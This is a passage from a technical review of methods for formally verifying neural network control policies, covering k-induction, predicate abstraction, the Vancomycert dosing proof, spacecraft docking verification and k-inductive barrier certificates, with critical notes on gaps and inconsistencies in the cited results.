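The first condition involves only the network, and the second only the environment. If both hold, J is closed. Conversely, if J is closed, a suitable bridge always exists, such as "s is in J and a = N(s)". But that bridge contains the whole network, so using it doesn't make the check any easier.

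A useful bridge usually has to include the state as well as the action. Zhou and Tripakis give the example of a counter that runs from 0 to 3, with a network that outputs either "add one" or "reset". If the bridge only restricts the output to these two actions, the environment part can combine the state 3 with "add one" and reach 4.

Their algorithm builds the bridge from boxes:

1. Take a box of states, at first the whole of J.
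2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on each network output for states in the box.
3. Check whether every state in the box, combined with every action within the bounds, leads back into J. If so, the box is finished.
4. If every combination leads out of J, then J is not closed, and the search ends.
5. Otherwise, cut the box in half along every dimension and treat each part in the same way.

The bound calculation uses AutoLiRPA, the core of the verifier α,β-CROWN, and the checks on the environment use Z3, a general-purpose solver.

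In the experiments, a policy steers a point through a square region. The position (x, y) changes by 0.1 times the network's two outputs. The point starts near (0.35, 0.65) and should reach the area around (0.85, 0.85) without leaving a safe rectangle. The candidate J is a slightly smaller rectangle, with x from 0.25 to 0.95 and y from 0.55 to 0.95. In a harder version, the environment multiplies each move by an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1. These are the times in seconds, with a limit of one hour:

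| Neurons in the two hidden layers | Fixed moves, one query | Fixed moves, split | Unpredictable moves, one query | Unpredictable moves, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 + 32 | 51.6 | 0.7 | 39.7 | 0.8 |
| 56 + 56 | 1,203.8 | 0.4 | Time-out | 0.5 |
| 128 + 128 | Time-out | 2.2 (not closed) | Time-out | 1.4 |
| 1,024 + 1,024 | Time-out | 1.9 | Time-out | 5.2 |

The split check gave an answer for all 18 combinations of network and environment. In one case, J was not closed. The policy may still be safe in that case, because a different rectangle might have worked.

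The speed-up is impressive, but the comparison favors the new method because the single query ran on Z3, which has no special techniques for neural networks. Zhou and Tripakis believed that existing network verifiers, including Marabou, could not handle constraints that involve both a network's input and its output, such as x′ = x + 0.1a. The current version of Marabou accepts such constraints, so it would be a fairer baseline.

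The test system also has only two state variables, so each cut turns a box into four. The largest network with unpredictable moves needed 102 cuts. With Aurora's 30 inputs, a single cut along every dimension would turn one box into about a billion. Cutting along fewer dimensions at a time is possible, but the number of boxes would probably still grow quickly.

Boxes can also fail on very simple systems. Under the early-stopping policy, the set of levels from 0 to 20 litres is closed, because near the top the policy adds exactly 20 − x litres. But in the box from 19.9 to 20, the policy adds between 0 and 0.1 litres, and the check may combine a level of 20 with an addition of 0.1 to get 20.1. Cutting the box in half reduces the excess to 0.05, and further cuts shrink it but never remove it. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that their algorithm may never stop. It needs some slack at the edge of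 the set. If the limit were 20.5 litres, seven cuts would be enough.

The tank has a much simpler bridge, x + a ≤ 20. The network part then takes a single query, which searches for a level x ≤ 20 with x + N(x) > 20. The environment part is trivial because the household can only remove water. Boxes cannot represent this condition because it links the state to the action.

### A network query inside a written proof

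Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, use a condition of exactly this form for a network that chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, so its concentration in the blood must never exceed a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$. In their model, a dose D contributes

$$C(D,t)=\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t}-e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

to the concentration after time t, where $k_a$ and $k_e$ describe how fast the patient's body absorbs and eliminates the drug, and $V_d$ is a volume. The contribution rises to a peak and then declines. The time of the peak does not depend on the dose, so the peak is simply κD, with a constant κ for each patient.

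The team searched for a condition on a single dose that would make every sequence of doses safe. If c is the concentration when the network chooses a dose N(c), the condition is

$$c+\kappa\,N(c)\le C_{\text{safe}}.$$

This is linear in the network's output, so Marabou can check it. The proof for any number of doses is then an ordinary induction. If the interval between doses is long enough, all earlier doses have passed their peaks by the time of the next one. Their combined contribution can only fall from c, and the new dose adds at most κN(c), so the total stays within the limit. The team wrote the induction in Rocq, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. A language called Vehicle translates one specification for both programs.

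Like the bounds in whiRL 2.0, the condition concerns one decision. It leads to a proof about all future decisions because the separate argument in Rocq shows that the concentration cannot exceed the limit between two doses. A person had to find both the condition and the argument, and Marabou alone could not have done the calculation with exponential functions.

The network has five inputs (concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight) and hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. It was trained on simulated doses chosen by a fixed rule, not through reinforcement learning, but the proof would be the same either way. A network that never gave any drug would also satisfy the condition, and Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well this network treats patients. They also report no solver times.

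The edge of the safe set is a problem here too, because only a dose of zero is acceptable at a concentration of exactly $C_{\text{safe}}$, but the exported network always outputs a slightly positive number. For concentrations within 1% of the limit, the team therefore proves only that the dose is below a small ε and counts such doses as zero. The guarantee holds only if the device gives no dose in these cases.

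The theorem also has a gap for patients who already have the drug in their blood. The formula for the total concentration adds up only the doses the network has chosen, so the initial amount disappears from the model after the first decision. The argument should still work if that amount is declining, but the printed theorem does not cover this case. Finally, Rocq accepts Marabou's result without checking it, and Sirman and colleagues note that an error in the solver or in Vehicle's translation could invalidate the proof.

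### Building the invariant from cells

Policy predicate abstraction constructs the set automatically, whereas in the methods so far a person chose the set or the condition. It uses a list of predicates, which are simple conditions on the state such as x ≤ 19 or x ≤ y. States that satisfy the same predicates form a cell. The algorithm draws an arrow from one cell to another if the policy can move at least one state in the first cell to a state in the second. It then collects every cell reachable by following arrows from cells that contain initial states.

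The collected cells together form an inductive invariant. They contain every initial state, and no transition leaves them, because the algorithm also collects any cell that a transition from a collected cell can reach. If none of the collected cells contains a bad state, the safety property holds for runs of any length. Each arrow between cells concerns one decision, so no query needs more than one copy of the network.

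If the arrows lead to a bad state, the path may be spurious, because the arrows along it can belong to different states in the same cells. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) showed how to use such paths to find better predicates. Its algorithm first ignores the policy and checks whether the environment would allow a run with the same actions. If not, it traces the condition that failed backwards along the path and adds the resulting conditions as predicates. If such a run exists, the algorithm applies the policy to the states in the run. If the policy chooses all the same actions, the run is a real violation. Otherwise, the algorithm takes the first state where the policy chooses a different action and separates it from a state in the same cell where the policy chooses the required one.

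The algorithm then rebuilds the cells and repeats the process. Vinzent and colleagues proved that it always ends with a proof or a real violation. This guarantee relies on their systems having finitely many states, which holds because every variable is a whole number within fixed limits.

With real-valued states, refinement can run into the same problem as k-induction. In the ReLU(2x) system, tracing the bad states x > 1 backwards gives the predicates x ≤ 1/2, x ≤ 1/4, x ≤ 1/8 and so on, none of which completes the proof. With the predicate x ≤ 0, the algorithm would finish immediately, because the cell x ≤ 0 has an arrow only to itself.

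The first version of the method, from 2022, required people to choose the predicates, and its speed depended heavily on how many they chose. Too few predicates made the cells so large that queries about the network became slow, while too many produced too many cells. The 2023 version started with no predicates and ended with between 19 and 128 in its successful safety proofs.

The team tested the algorithm on block-stacking tasks, a sliding-tile puzzle and a transport task. The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. Of 27 combinations of task and policy, it proved 14 safe, found violations in 6 and left 7 undecided after 12 hours. With witness splitting, the rule described above for separating states, the safety proofs took between 9 seconds and almost 12 hours.

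The team also encoded the same problems for nuXmv, an established verification program for hardware and software. One of its methods combines predicate abstraction with k-induction. None of nuXmv's methods proved any policy safe, though on three of the six unsafe policies at least one found the violation faster. These results are little evidence about k-induction on neural policies in general, because nuXmv has no special techniques for neural networks and had to treat each policy as a large set of ordinary constraints. Running k-induction with Marabou on the same puzzles would be a fairer test.

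No safe invariant exists if a policy sometimes fails by bad luck, for example when a block may slip and fall at random. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) therefore computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. If the environment is also unpredictable in ways that have no known probability, the bounds apply to the worst case. The algorithm finished its analysis on 16 of 32 problems. For one policy with four blocks, it found a probability between 17% and 19% after about two hours. For most of the sliding-tile puzzles, it had only narrowed the range to between 10% and 100% when it reached its limit of 12 hours or 4 GB of memory.

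### Growing and shrinking sets

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* describes two searches that need neither predicates nor a candidate set. Both follow the transitions forwards, one from the initial states and the other from all states.

The minimal search starts with the set I₀ of initial states and computes the sets I₁, I₂ and so on of states that runs can reach after one step, two steps and so on. It stops when a new set contains only states that already appeared in an earlier one. The sets together then contain exactly the reachable states, which is the smallest possible inductive invariant. If all of these states are good, the property is true. (The printed algorithm starts checking at I₁, so the initial states need a separate check.)

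The maximal search starts with the set M₀ of all states, reachable or not, and computes the set M₁ of all their successors, then the successors of those, and so on. Each set contains the next one. If some $M_k$ contains only good states, and the first k states of every run are also good, the property is true. The invariant consists of $M_k$ and the first k states of every run. A transition from $M_k$ leads to $M_{k+1}$, which lies inside $M_k$, so no transition leaves $M_k$. Despite the search's name, this invariant is not necessarily the largest one.

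Any property the maximal search proves with some k ≥ 1 is also k-inductive for the same k. The base case holds because the first k states of every run are good. In the inductive step, the last state $s_k$ is reached from some state in k transitions, so it belongs to $M_k$ and is good. The maximal search doesn't use k-induction's most useful assumption, that the states before $s_k$ are good.

The converse is false. Suppose the model of the tank includes levels up to 25 litres. At 25 litres, the early-stopping policy adds nothing and the household may draw nothing, so the level can stay there forever. Every $M_k$ then contains a bad state, so the maximal search never succeeds, although ordinary induction proves the property. The search works only if the system reaches good states within a fixed number of steps from every state, including bad ones, and then remains in good states. For example,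 if x can start anywhere from 0 to 100 and each step replaces it with ReLU(0.5x), x is always below 1 after seven steps.

The minimal search can succeed where k-induction fails at every k, as the ReLU(2x) system shows:

| System | k-induction | Minimal search | Maximal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stopping tank, levels up to 25 | k = 1 | Ends after 21 steps | Never ends |
| (x, y) moves to (y, ReLU(0.5x)) | k = 2 | Ends after 1 step | Never ends |
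| x moves to ReLU(2x), starting at 0 | Fails for every k | Ends after 1 step | Never ends |

However, the minimal search requires a harder check at each step. To show that a set adds no new states, it must show that every state in the set also lies on some shorter path from an initial state. A query that only searches for one bad sequence cannot express this condition.

### The Cart Pole results

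Hosseini and colleagues tested the two searches on Cart Pole, the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The property requires the cart to stay within 1 unit of the centre and the pole's angle θ to stay at or below a limit ε. (As printed, the limit applies to only one side, so a pole that falls the other way would pass.) They trained three recurrent policies. Their program first tries a fast approximate method and then an exact one, but only the exact one settled any of the Cart Pole cases. The searches could go up to nine steps deep. The published table gives these results:

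| Policy | ε = π/40 | ε = π/30 | ε = π/20 | ε = π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of 16 | 2.7 s, depth 2 | 2.3 s, depth 1 | 2.0 s, depth 1 | 2.3 s, depth 1 |
| One layer of 32 | 41.3 s, depth 3, minimal | Time-out | 7,571.2 s, depth 8, no invariant marked | Time-out |
| Two layers of 16 | 9.8 s, depth 1, maximal | 5.3 s, depth 1, maximal | 9.3 s, depth 1, maximal | 11.7 s, depth 2, minimal |

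According to Hosseini and colleagues, the policy with one layer of 16 neurons violates all four limits, and the one with two layers satisfies all four. They describe the policy with 32 neurons only as more challenging.

The results in the row for the 32-neuron policy are inconsistent. The minimal search collects the reachable states, which do not depend on ε. If it had found them all at depth 3 and the angle never exceeded π/40, the searches for the three larger limits should also have ended at depth 3 with a proof. Instead, two timed out, and the third ran to depth 8 and has no mark for either kind of invariant. If that entry stands for a violation of the limit π/20, the proof for π/40 must be wrong.

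The other two rows also have problems. A run that exceeds π/10 at the first step also exceeds π/40 at that step, but the table lists the violation of π/40 at depth 2. Similarly, a maximal invariant that proves the limit π/40 at depth 1 would also prove π/10 at depth 1. Reversing the column order would resolve both conflicts, so the columns may be mislabelled, but it would not fix the row for the 32-neuron policy.

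The maximal invariants at depth 1 are hard to explain in any order. For the maximal search to succeed at that depth, every state would have to satisfy the property immediately or after one step. But the model includes carts up to 4.8 units from the centre, and a cart that far away can hardly be within 1 unit of the centre one step later. The program may have used a smaller set of states than the paper describes. Until someone reruns the experiment, the claim that the two-layer policy balances the pole forever is weakly supported, even within the model's simplified physics.

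### No common benchmark

The published results of these methods are difficult to compare:

| Source | Largest network with a positive result | Time for that network | Test system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir and colleagues | 48 neurons | Seconds | Internet congestion control |
| Zhou and Tripakis | 2,048 neurons | 2 to 5 seconds | Point moving in a plane |
| Sirman and colleagues | 192 neurons | Not reported | Antibiotic dosing |
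| Vinzent and colleagues | 128 neurons | 82 seconds to 12 hours | Blocks and sliding tiles |
| Hosseini and colleagues | 32 neurons | 5 to 41 seconds | Cart Pole |

A person proposed the rectangle in which the 2,048-neuron network had to keep a point, but no one supplied a candidate set for the 128-neuron networks. The result for Aurora only bounds one decision. None of these papers tests its method on another paper's system. Only Amir and colleagues also ran k-induction with a solver designed for neural networks, and the properties of Aurora they proved with it differ from those in their invariant searches.

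In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compare tools for verifying single decisions on shared tasks, including aircraft collision avoidance and Cart Pole. They say verification over many steps lacks standard benchmarks because an environment's dynamics, its uncertainty and requirements over time are hard to model. A benchmark for single decisions needs only a network and a condition on its inputs and outputs. Benchmarks for longer runs must also specify the environment model, because a policy may be provably safe in one model but not in a slightly more permissive one.

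## Retraining a spacecraft controller so that induction succeeds

When a proof fails because a policy behaves irregularly, another option is to train a different policy. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) did this for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. Their k-induction queries failed on the original network, so they changed the network, its inputs and its reward until the solver returned UNSAT for every region they checked. They proved a property weaker than docking, although the paper's abstract presents the result as a proof of liveness.

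### The docking task

A spacecraft called the deputy approaches a second one, the chief, in a plane. Four numbers describe the state: the deputy's position (x, y) in metres, with the chief at the origin, and its velocities $v_x$ and $v_y$ in metres per second. The policy reads the state and outputs two thrust forces, $F_x$ and $F_y$, each between −1 and 1 newton. The deputy has a mass of 12 kg and moves according to

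$$\dot v_x = 2n\,v_y+3n^2x+\frac{F_x}{12},\qquad \dot v_y=-2n\,v_x+\frac{F_y}{12},\qquad n=0.001027.$$

The terms containing n come from the orbit around the Earth and are tiny at short range. Full thrust changes a velocity by about 0.083 m/s each second.

*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes the benchmark's competition version, in which the controller holds each thrust for one second. Over a fixed interval, the equations have an exact solution in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust. The policy and its environment together are therefore piecewise linear, which suits Marabou. Each state also has exactly one successor, so the model has none of the impossible transitions that cause problems in networking.

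The deputy has to enter a circle of radius 0.5 metres around the chief. For verification, Mandal and colleagues replaced the circle with a square 0.7 metres wide, which fits inside it and needs only linear inequalities. The deputy must also obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as it gets closer:

$$\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}\;\le\;0.2+2n\sqrt{x^2+y^2}.$$

Earlier work on this benchmark used bounded checks. *POLAR-Express* (2023), for example, considers only the speed limit, over 120 control steps. The new study applies k-induction to docking, with no limit on the number of steps.

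### The detour

The original policy had two hidden layers of 256 neurons. Queries about it took a long time, and in many regions the solver found counterexamples at every k the team tried.

One of these counterexamples starts at about (0.53, 0.51), almost at rest and only 24 cm outside the docking circle. The policy moves the deputy steadily away from the chief and turns it around only after many steps. This is a real run of the model, and a policy that takes such a detour may still dock every time. But a proof that requires progress within k steps fails whenever the detour lasts longer than k steps.

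A direct proof of docking would need even longer queries. In simulations for the companion paper, *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, the policies took at least 50 steps on average to dock and often followed a spiral path.

### Changes to the network and its training

| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Two of 256 neurons (tanh) | Two of 20 neurons (ReLU) |
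| Observations | Position, velocities, speed, current speed limit | Position, velocities |
| Starting distance in training | 150 m | 5 m |
| Docking radius in training | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| Distance in the reward | Straight-line | Manhattan |

The smaller network probably docks almost as well. In the companion paper's simulations, a policy with two layers of 16 neurons docked in every run and took 50 steps on average, compared with 51 for two layers of 200. Compliance with the speed limit varied erratically from network to network, with two layers of 32 neurons obeying it in 5% of runs and two layers of 64 in all of them. Those policies came from the original training procedure, so the figures are only a rough guide to how policies from the redesigned one would perform.

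Dropping the speed and the speed limit from the observations loses no information, because both can be computed from the four remaining numbers. Both are nonlinear functions of those numbers, so the solver would have had to approximate them if they had been kept. Mandal and colleagues also expected the policy to learn fewer irregular paths without these two observations.

The smaller docking radius gives the policy more training near the chief. A training run ends when the deputy docks, so with a radius of 0.5 metres the policy would never have been trained inside the region that the verification treats as the goal.

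The Manhattan distance is |x| + |y|, the length of a path that runs parallel to the axes. It is piecewise linear, whereas the straight-line distance contains a square root. If the deputy moves from (0, 5) to (1, 4.5), its straight-line distance falls from 5 to about 4.6 metres, but its Manhattan distance rises from 5 to 5.5. A policy rewarded for reducing the straight-line distance can therefore fail a test of whether the Manhattan distance falls, so the team used the same distance in the reward and in the property.

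With d for the Manhattan distance, the new distance reward for one step is

$$2\left(2^{-d_{\text{new}}/5}-2^{-d_{\text{old}}/5}\right)+2\left(2^{-d_{\text{new}}/0.5}-2^{-d_{\text{old}}/0.5}\right).$$

The second part matters only close to the chief. Moving from 5 metres to 4 earns about 0.15, while the last metre earns about 1.76.

Mandal and colleagues credit the reward in particular with removing the detours. From the same starting point, the retrained policy steers almost straight towards the chief. The reward formula alone does not fully explain this. Each step's reward is the new value minus the old one, so the total over a run depends only on the first and last distances. A detour that ends in the same place as a direct route therefore earns the same total, unless training gives less weight to later rewards, as it usually does. The team made all the changes together and did not test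 them separately, so the smaller network or the shorter starting distance may have contributed as much.

### The property and its proof

A standard way to prove that something eventually happens is to find a ranking function, a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. The deputy's distance to the chief, the obvious candidate, does not always fall, because a deputy that is moving away needs time to brake and gets farther away until it stops.

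The team therefore accepted a fall in speed as an alternative. Let D = |x| + |y| be the Manhattan distance and V = |$v_x$| + |$v_y$| the corresponding measure of speed, and let the subscript count steps. The property is that, from every state,

$$D_k<D_0-\varepsilon\quad\text{or}\quad V_k<V_0-\varepsilon$$

for some k, where ε is a fixed positive number. After k steps, the deputy must be closer or slower by more than ε.

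From this, Mandal and colleagues prove that the distance must fall at some point:

1. Suppose that from some state onwards, the distance never falls from one step to the next.
2. Then the distance after k steps is never below the distance at the start, so the first alternative is false and V must fall by more than ε.
3. The same argument applies to the state at the end of those k steps, and so on. After m such stretches, V is below $V_0-m\varepsilon$.
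4. For large enough m, this is negative. But V is a sum of absolute values, so this is impossible.

For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and V starts at 0.4. Forty successive falls would make V negative, so there can be at most 39. If each stretch takes at most 12 one-second steps, the distance must fall at some step within 480 seconds.

The paper never gives the value of ε, which strongly affects the time limit. The companion paper uses ε = 10⁻⁷ for a similar condition. With that value, the same calculation allows almost four million successive falls and a wait of about a year and a half.

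### 71 regions, all UNSAT

The query searches for a state from which neither D nor V has fallen by more than ε after k steps:

$$\exists s_0.\;\; D_k\ge D_0-\varepsilon\;\wedge\;V_k\ge V_0-\varepsilon,$$

where $s_0$ lies in a given region and k copies of the network determine the later states. The team considered positions with |x| and |y| up to 25 metres and velocities up to 0.2 m/s in each direction. They divided these states into 25 regions by position and tried k = 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 in each. If the search in a region timed out, they split the region further. Each query could take up to 5,000 seconds.

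They ended up with 71 regions, and the solver returned UNSAT for all of them:

| | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Run time in seconds | 0.02 | 1.76 | 193.62 | 4,295.86 |

A few hard regions took nearly all the run time. The total was about 3.8 hours, not counting time spent on larger regions that timed out before the team split them.

At k = 12, a query contains 480 hidden ReLUs, twice as many as the Aurora query that took 4.5 hours. But it has only four free inputs at any k, because the first state determines all the others. In the Aurora query, the solver could choose a new observation at every step. Splitting the states into small regions also helps by giving the solver tighter bounds.

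The regions close to the chief were the hardest, probably partly because of the Manhattan distance. If the deputy is at (0.1, 3) and drifts toward the y-axis at 0.2 m/s, it crosses the axis after half a second. Then |x| grows, and even at full thrust the policy needs more than two seconds to stop the drift. The companion paper describes the same pattern in attempts to prove properties such as a falling distance, where the counterexamples lay mostly in a cone around one of the axes. It concludes that these counterexamples limit the practicality of k-induction. Accepting a falling speed as an alternative helps here, because V falls while the policy brakes.

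Mandal and colleagues also simulated runs from random starting points and found no violation of the property. This helps check for errors in the encoding, though random runs can easily miss rare violations.

### Why the deputy might still never dock

The property requires the deputy to be closer or slower after k steps, but it allows the deputy to lose the gain again. Suppose a policy makes the deputy swing back and forth along the line y = 1, always pushing it towards x = 0 with a thrust of 0.3 newtons. (Small extra thrusts of a few thousandths of a newton can cancel the orbital effects.) The deputy starts at rest at x = 0.8:

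| Time in seconds | x | $v_x$ | D | V | Change in the next second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | D falls by 0.0125 |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | D falls by 0.1125 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | V falls by 0.025 |
| 12 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | V falls by 0.025 |
| 16 | −0.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | D falls by 0.0125 |

After 16 seconds, the deputy swings back the same way. It gets closer on the way in and slows down on the way out, so with ε = 0.01 the property holds at every step with k = 1, even though the deputy never comes within a metre of the chief. The verified property does not rule out this motion, though nothing suggests that the retrained policy produces it.

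Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not establish docking. They name a second property that they would still need, and leave it to future work: once the deputy is moving towards the chief, it gets closer by more than ε within k steps. Formally,

$$D_1<D_0\;\Rightarrow\;\exists k.\; D_k<D_0-\varepsilon.$$

As written, this formula would not be enough either. The swinging deputy also satisfies it, because whenever its distance falls, it falls by at least 0.0125 in that same second. The formula does not require the deputy to still be approaching at the end of the k steps.

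A single quantity that combines distance and speed, D + cV for some positive constant c, would close this gap. If this sum fell by more than ε within k steps from every state outside the goal, the deputy could not avoid the goal forever. The swinging deputy fails this condition because the sum returns to its old value every 16 seconds. The sum is piecewise linear, so Marabou could check the condition in the same way, but the retrained policy may not satisfy it for any c.

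The proof also assumes that the property holds in every state the deputy visits, but the queries cover only starting states inside the box of positions and velocities. The deputy can leave this box. If it starts at x = 25 metres with an outward velocity of 0.2 m/s, it is at about 25.16 metres one second later even if it brakes at full thrust, so no policy can make the box an inductive invariant. The deputy can also exceed the velocity bounds without breaking the speed limit, which is about 0.25 m/s at a distance of 25 metres. Repairing the proof would require finding a smaller set of states that the deputy never leaves, or extending the queries to every state it can reach.

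Another problem arises when the deputy is at rest at the chief's position, the origin. D and V are then both zero and cannot fall, so the query is SAT for every k and every policy over any region that contains this state. The team probably excluded the goal, where the property does not matter, but the paper does not mention it. A later study of the same task, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026), explicitly stops following states once they have docked within the speed limit.

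The division into 25 regions is also unclear. The paper's phrase "5 × 5 regions" could mean a five-by-five grid of squares 10 metres wide, which would cover the whole box, or 25 squares with 5-metre sides, which would cover only a quarter of it. The team published its code, so anyone can check both points.

The result still shows that the deputy can never stop for good inside the box but outside the goal, because D and V would then stop changing. The proof also covers positions at least five times as far from the chief as the starting points in training. But the box is small compared with the original task, with about 3.5% of the area of a circle with a 150-metre radius.

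Hobbs, who co-wrote the docking study, Lyons and colleagues (2025) later described the collaboration, in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, as having proved that the deputy eventually docks. The k-induction result does not support that description, although the certificates in the companion paper do prove docking for a differently trained policy. Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Evolution*, give full proofs for simpler controllers, showing that certain linear control laws dock within a fixed number of steps and then stay docked, from starting points just over a metre away.

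### How this differs from textbook k-induction

The docking query follows the policy for k steps from any state in a region and compares the last state with the first, where k is the number of steps over which the policy has to make progress. Unlike the inductive step for a safety property, it does not assume that any states are good. Like the liveness query in whiRL 2.0, it needs no base case.

A larger k is therefore not always better. If a safety property is k-inductive, it is also (k + 1)-inductive, but a deputy that is closer after one step may be no closer after two. This happens to the swinging deputy one second before it crosses x = 0, when x is 0.1875 and $v_x$ is −0.175. After one second, D has fallen, so the property holds there for k = 1. After two, x is −0.1875 and $v_x$ is again −0.175, so D and V have returned to their initial values and the property fails for k = 2.

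This makes the search harder than necessary, because every state in a region must show progress after exactly the same number of steps. Suppose half the states in a region show progress only at step 3 and the other half only at step 4. Then the query is SAT for both k = 3 and k = 4. The team could instead have searched for a state without progress at any of the steps from 1 to k. The proof would still work, because it allows a different k for each state, and increasing k could never turn an UNSAT query SAT. Some regions might not have needed splitting, although each query would contain more constraints.

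### Polar coordinates

Before settling on the Manhattan distance, Mandal and colleagues tried describing the deputy's position by its straight-line distance r from the chief and an angle θ. The property is then simply that after k steps, either r or its rate of change $\dot r$ has fallen by more than ε. If $\dot r$ keeps falling, it eventually becomes negative, which means the deputy is approaching the chief.

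Training a policy with these inputs worked after some adjustments, for example to the learning rate and the order of the observations, but the equations of motion made verification difficult. The next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust in the original coordinates, but in polar coordinates it involves sines, cosines, a square root and an arctangent. The team tried to approximate these with OVERT, which encloses nonlinear functions between piecewise linear ones, but the result was too complex to verify. Polar coordinates simplified the property but moved the nonlinearity into the dynamics, where it recurs at every step of a query. With the Manhattan distance, the property and the dynamics both stay piecewise linear.

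### Grids and tubes

The team also tried to prove docking by dividing the states into cells connected by arrows that each stood for one step, much as in policy predicate abstraction. The grid covered positions up to 10 metres and velocities up to 1.6 m/s. If no path of arrows outside the goal forms a cycle or leaves the grid, the deputy must eventually dock.

An arrow from a cell to itself is a cycle, so the team had to rule these out. If a velocity keeps the same sign throughout a cell, the deputy drifts in one direction and must leave, so the arrow can be ignored. Where the sign can change, they made the cell so narrow in velocity, about ±0.0002 m/s, that the deputy would leave it within a step.

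Longer cycles remained however finely the team divided the grid, and every cell had a path out of the grid. One published path starts about 5 metres from the chief in each direction and at first heads inwards. Then the y velocity changes sign, and within five arrows y goes from less than 2.4 metres to more than 8.5. The cells along this stretch allow y speeds of at most 0.09 m/s, so a real deputy would need more than a minute to cover the distance. The path covers it in five one-second steps because each arrow can start from a different state in the cell than the one the previous arrow reached, for example one right at the edge.

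The companion paper reports that such cycles appear even when the deputy always docks, and even in very small cells. It attributes them to states with velocities near zero, whose next move is hard to predict, especially near the docking region. Smaller cells would also require more computation, because halving their width in all four dimensions produces 16 times as many.

Two further attempts used sequences of sets, called tubes. In the forward version, each set must contain every state that the deputy can reach from the previous set in k steps, and the last set must lie inside the goal. Mandal and colleagues could not find a sequence that shrank enough to fit inside the goal. In the backward version, the sequence starts at the goal, and each new set may contain only states that lead into the previous one. They had difficulty finding sets large enough to reach back to the starting states.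 They eventually gave up on grids and tubes and trained a second network alongside the policy to serve as a certificate.

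## Learned certificates that use k-induction

A certificate is a function that assigns a number to each state, and the way this number changes along transitions proves a property of every run. Researchers can train a neural network as this function and then check it with a solver. With k-induction, a simpler function can pass the check, and in a few experiments this allowed a proof where the check otherwise timed out. But the certificate that proved docking for the spacecraft uses ordinary induction.

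### A function in place of a set

Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates in 2004. In the ordinary form, a barrier certificate is a function B with a threshold δ such that:

- B(x) ≤ δ in every initial state;
- B(x) > δ in every bad state;
- if B(x) ≤ δ, then B(x′) ≤ δ for every state x′ that can follow x.

The states with B ≤ δ then form an inductive invariant without bad states, so the system is safe. Looking for a function instead of a set helps because training works by gradual improvement. A set either contains a bad state or does not, but if B is 0.9 in a bad state where it should be above 1, training can reduce the error of at least 0.1.

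Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, give a k-inductive version with three thresholds, γ ≤ δ < η. For all states $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_k$ that follow one another, it requires

$$\begin{aligned}
x_0 \text{ initial} &\;\Rightarrow\; \max_{0\le i<k} B(x_i)\le\gamma,\\
x_0 \text{ bad} &\;\Rightarrow\; B(x_0)\ge\eta,\\
\max_{0\le i<k} B(x_i)\le\delta &\;\Rightarrow\; B(x_k)\le\delta.
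\end{aligned}$$

If B is at or below δ for k consecutive states, it must also be at or below δ in the next state. The top and bottom lines are therefore the base case and the inductive step for the property B ≤ δ. The proof also works with γ = δ, but a gap between the thresholds gives training some margin for error.

### What a larger k changes

Take the earlier system in which (x, y) moves to (y, ReLU(0.5x)), with y > 1 as the bad states. With k = 2, the function B = y is a certificate for δ = 1. With k = 1 it is not, because of states like (10, 0.5), but max(y, x/2) is. These are the values of both functions along one run:

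| Step | State | y | max(y, x/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | (0.25, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.125 |

The value of y rises from 0.2 to 0.5 before it falls. The other function never rises, because it includes the next value of y.

The same conversion works for any k-inductive certificate B. The highest value B can take in the current state and the next k − 1 states is an ordinary certificate, just as every k-inductive property contains an ordinary invariant. But this function depends on the policy and the environment over k − 1 steps, so a network trained to compute it may have to be much larger than one for B.

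Alavi and colleagues state that, for every k, a system is safe if and only if it has a k-inductive certificate. A certificate implies safety by the usual k-induction argument. For the converse, suppose the system is safe, and let B equal γ in every reachable state and η in all others. Then B is γ in initial states and their successors, and η in bad states. If B is at most δ for k states in a row, the last of them is reachable, so the next state is also reachable and B is γ there.

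This function works for k = 1 as well as for k = 100, so a larger k makes more functions acceptable as certificates but does not make more systems provable. The theorem does not help find a certificate, because computing this B requires knowing which states are reachable. It is compatible with the undecidability theorem because, although every safe system has a certificate, some have none that is a ReLU network with rational weights.

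### Trained policies with noisy sensors

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests k-inductive certificates on already trained neural policies for four standard simulations, including Cart Pole and a pendulum. At each step, the policy receives the state with random noise of at most r added to each variable, and the certificate must hold for every possible noise value.

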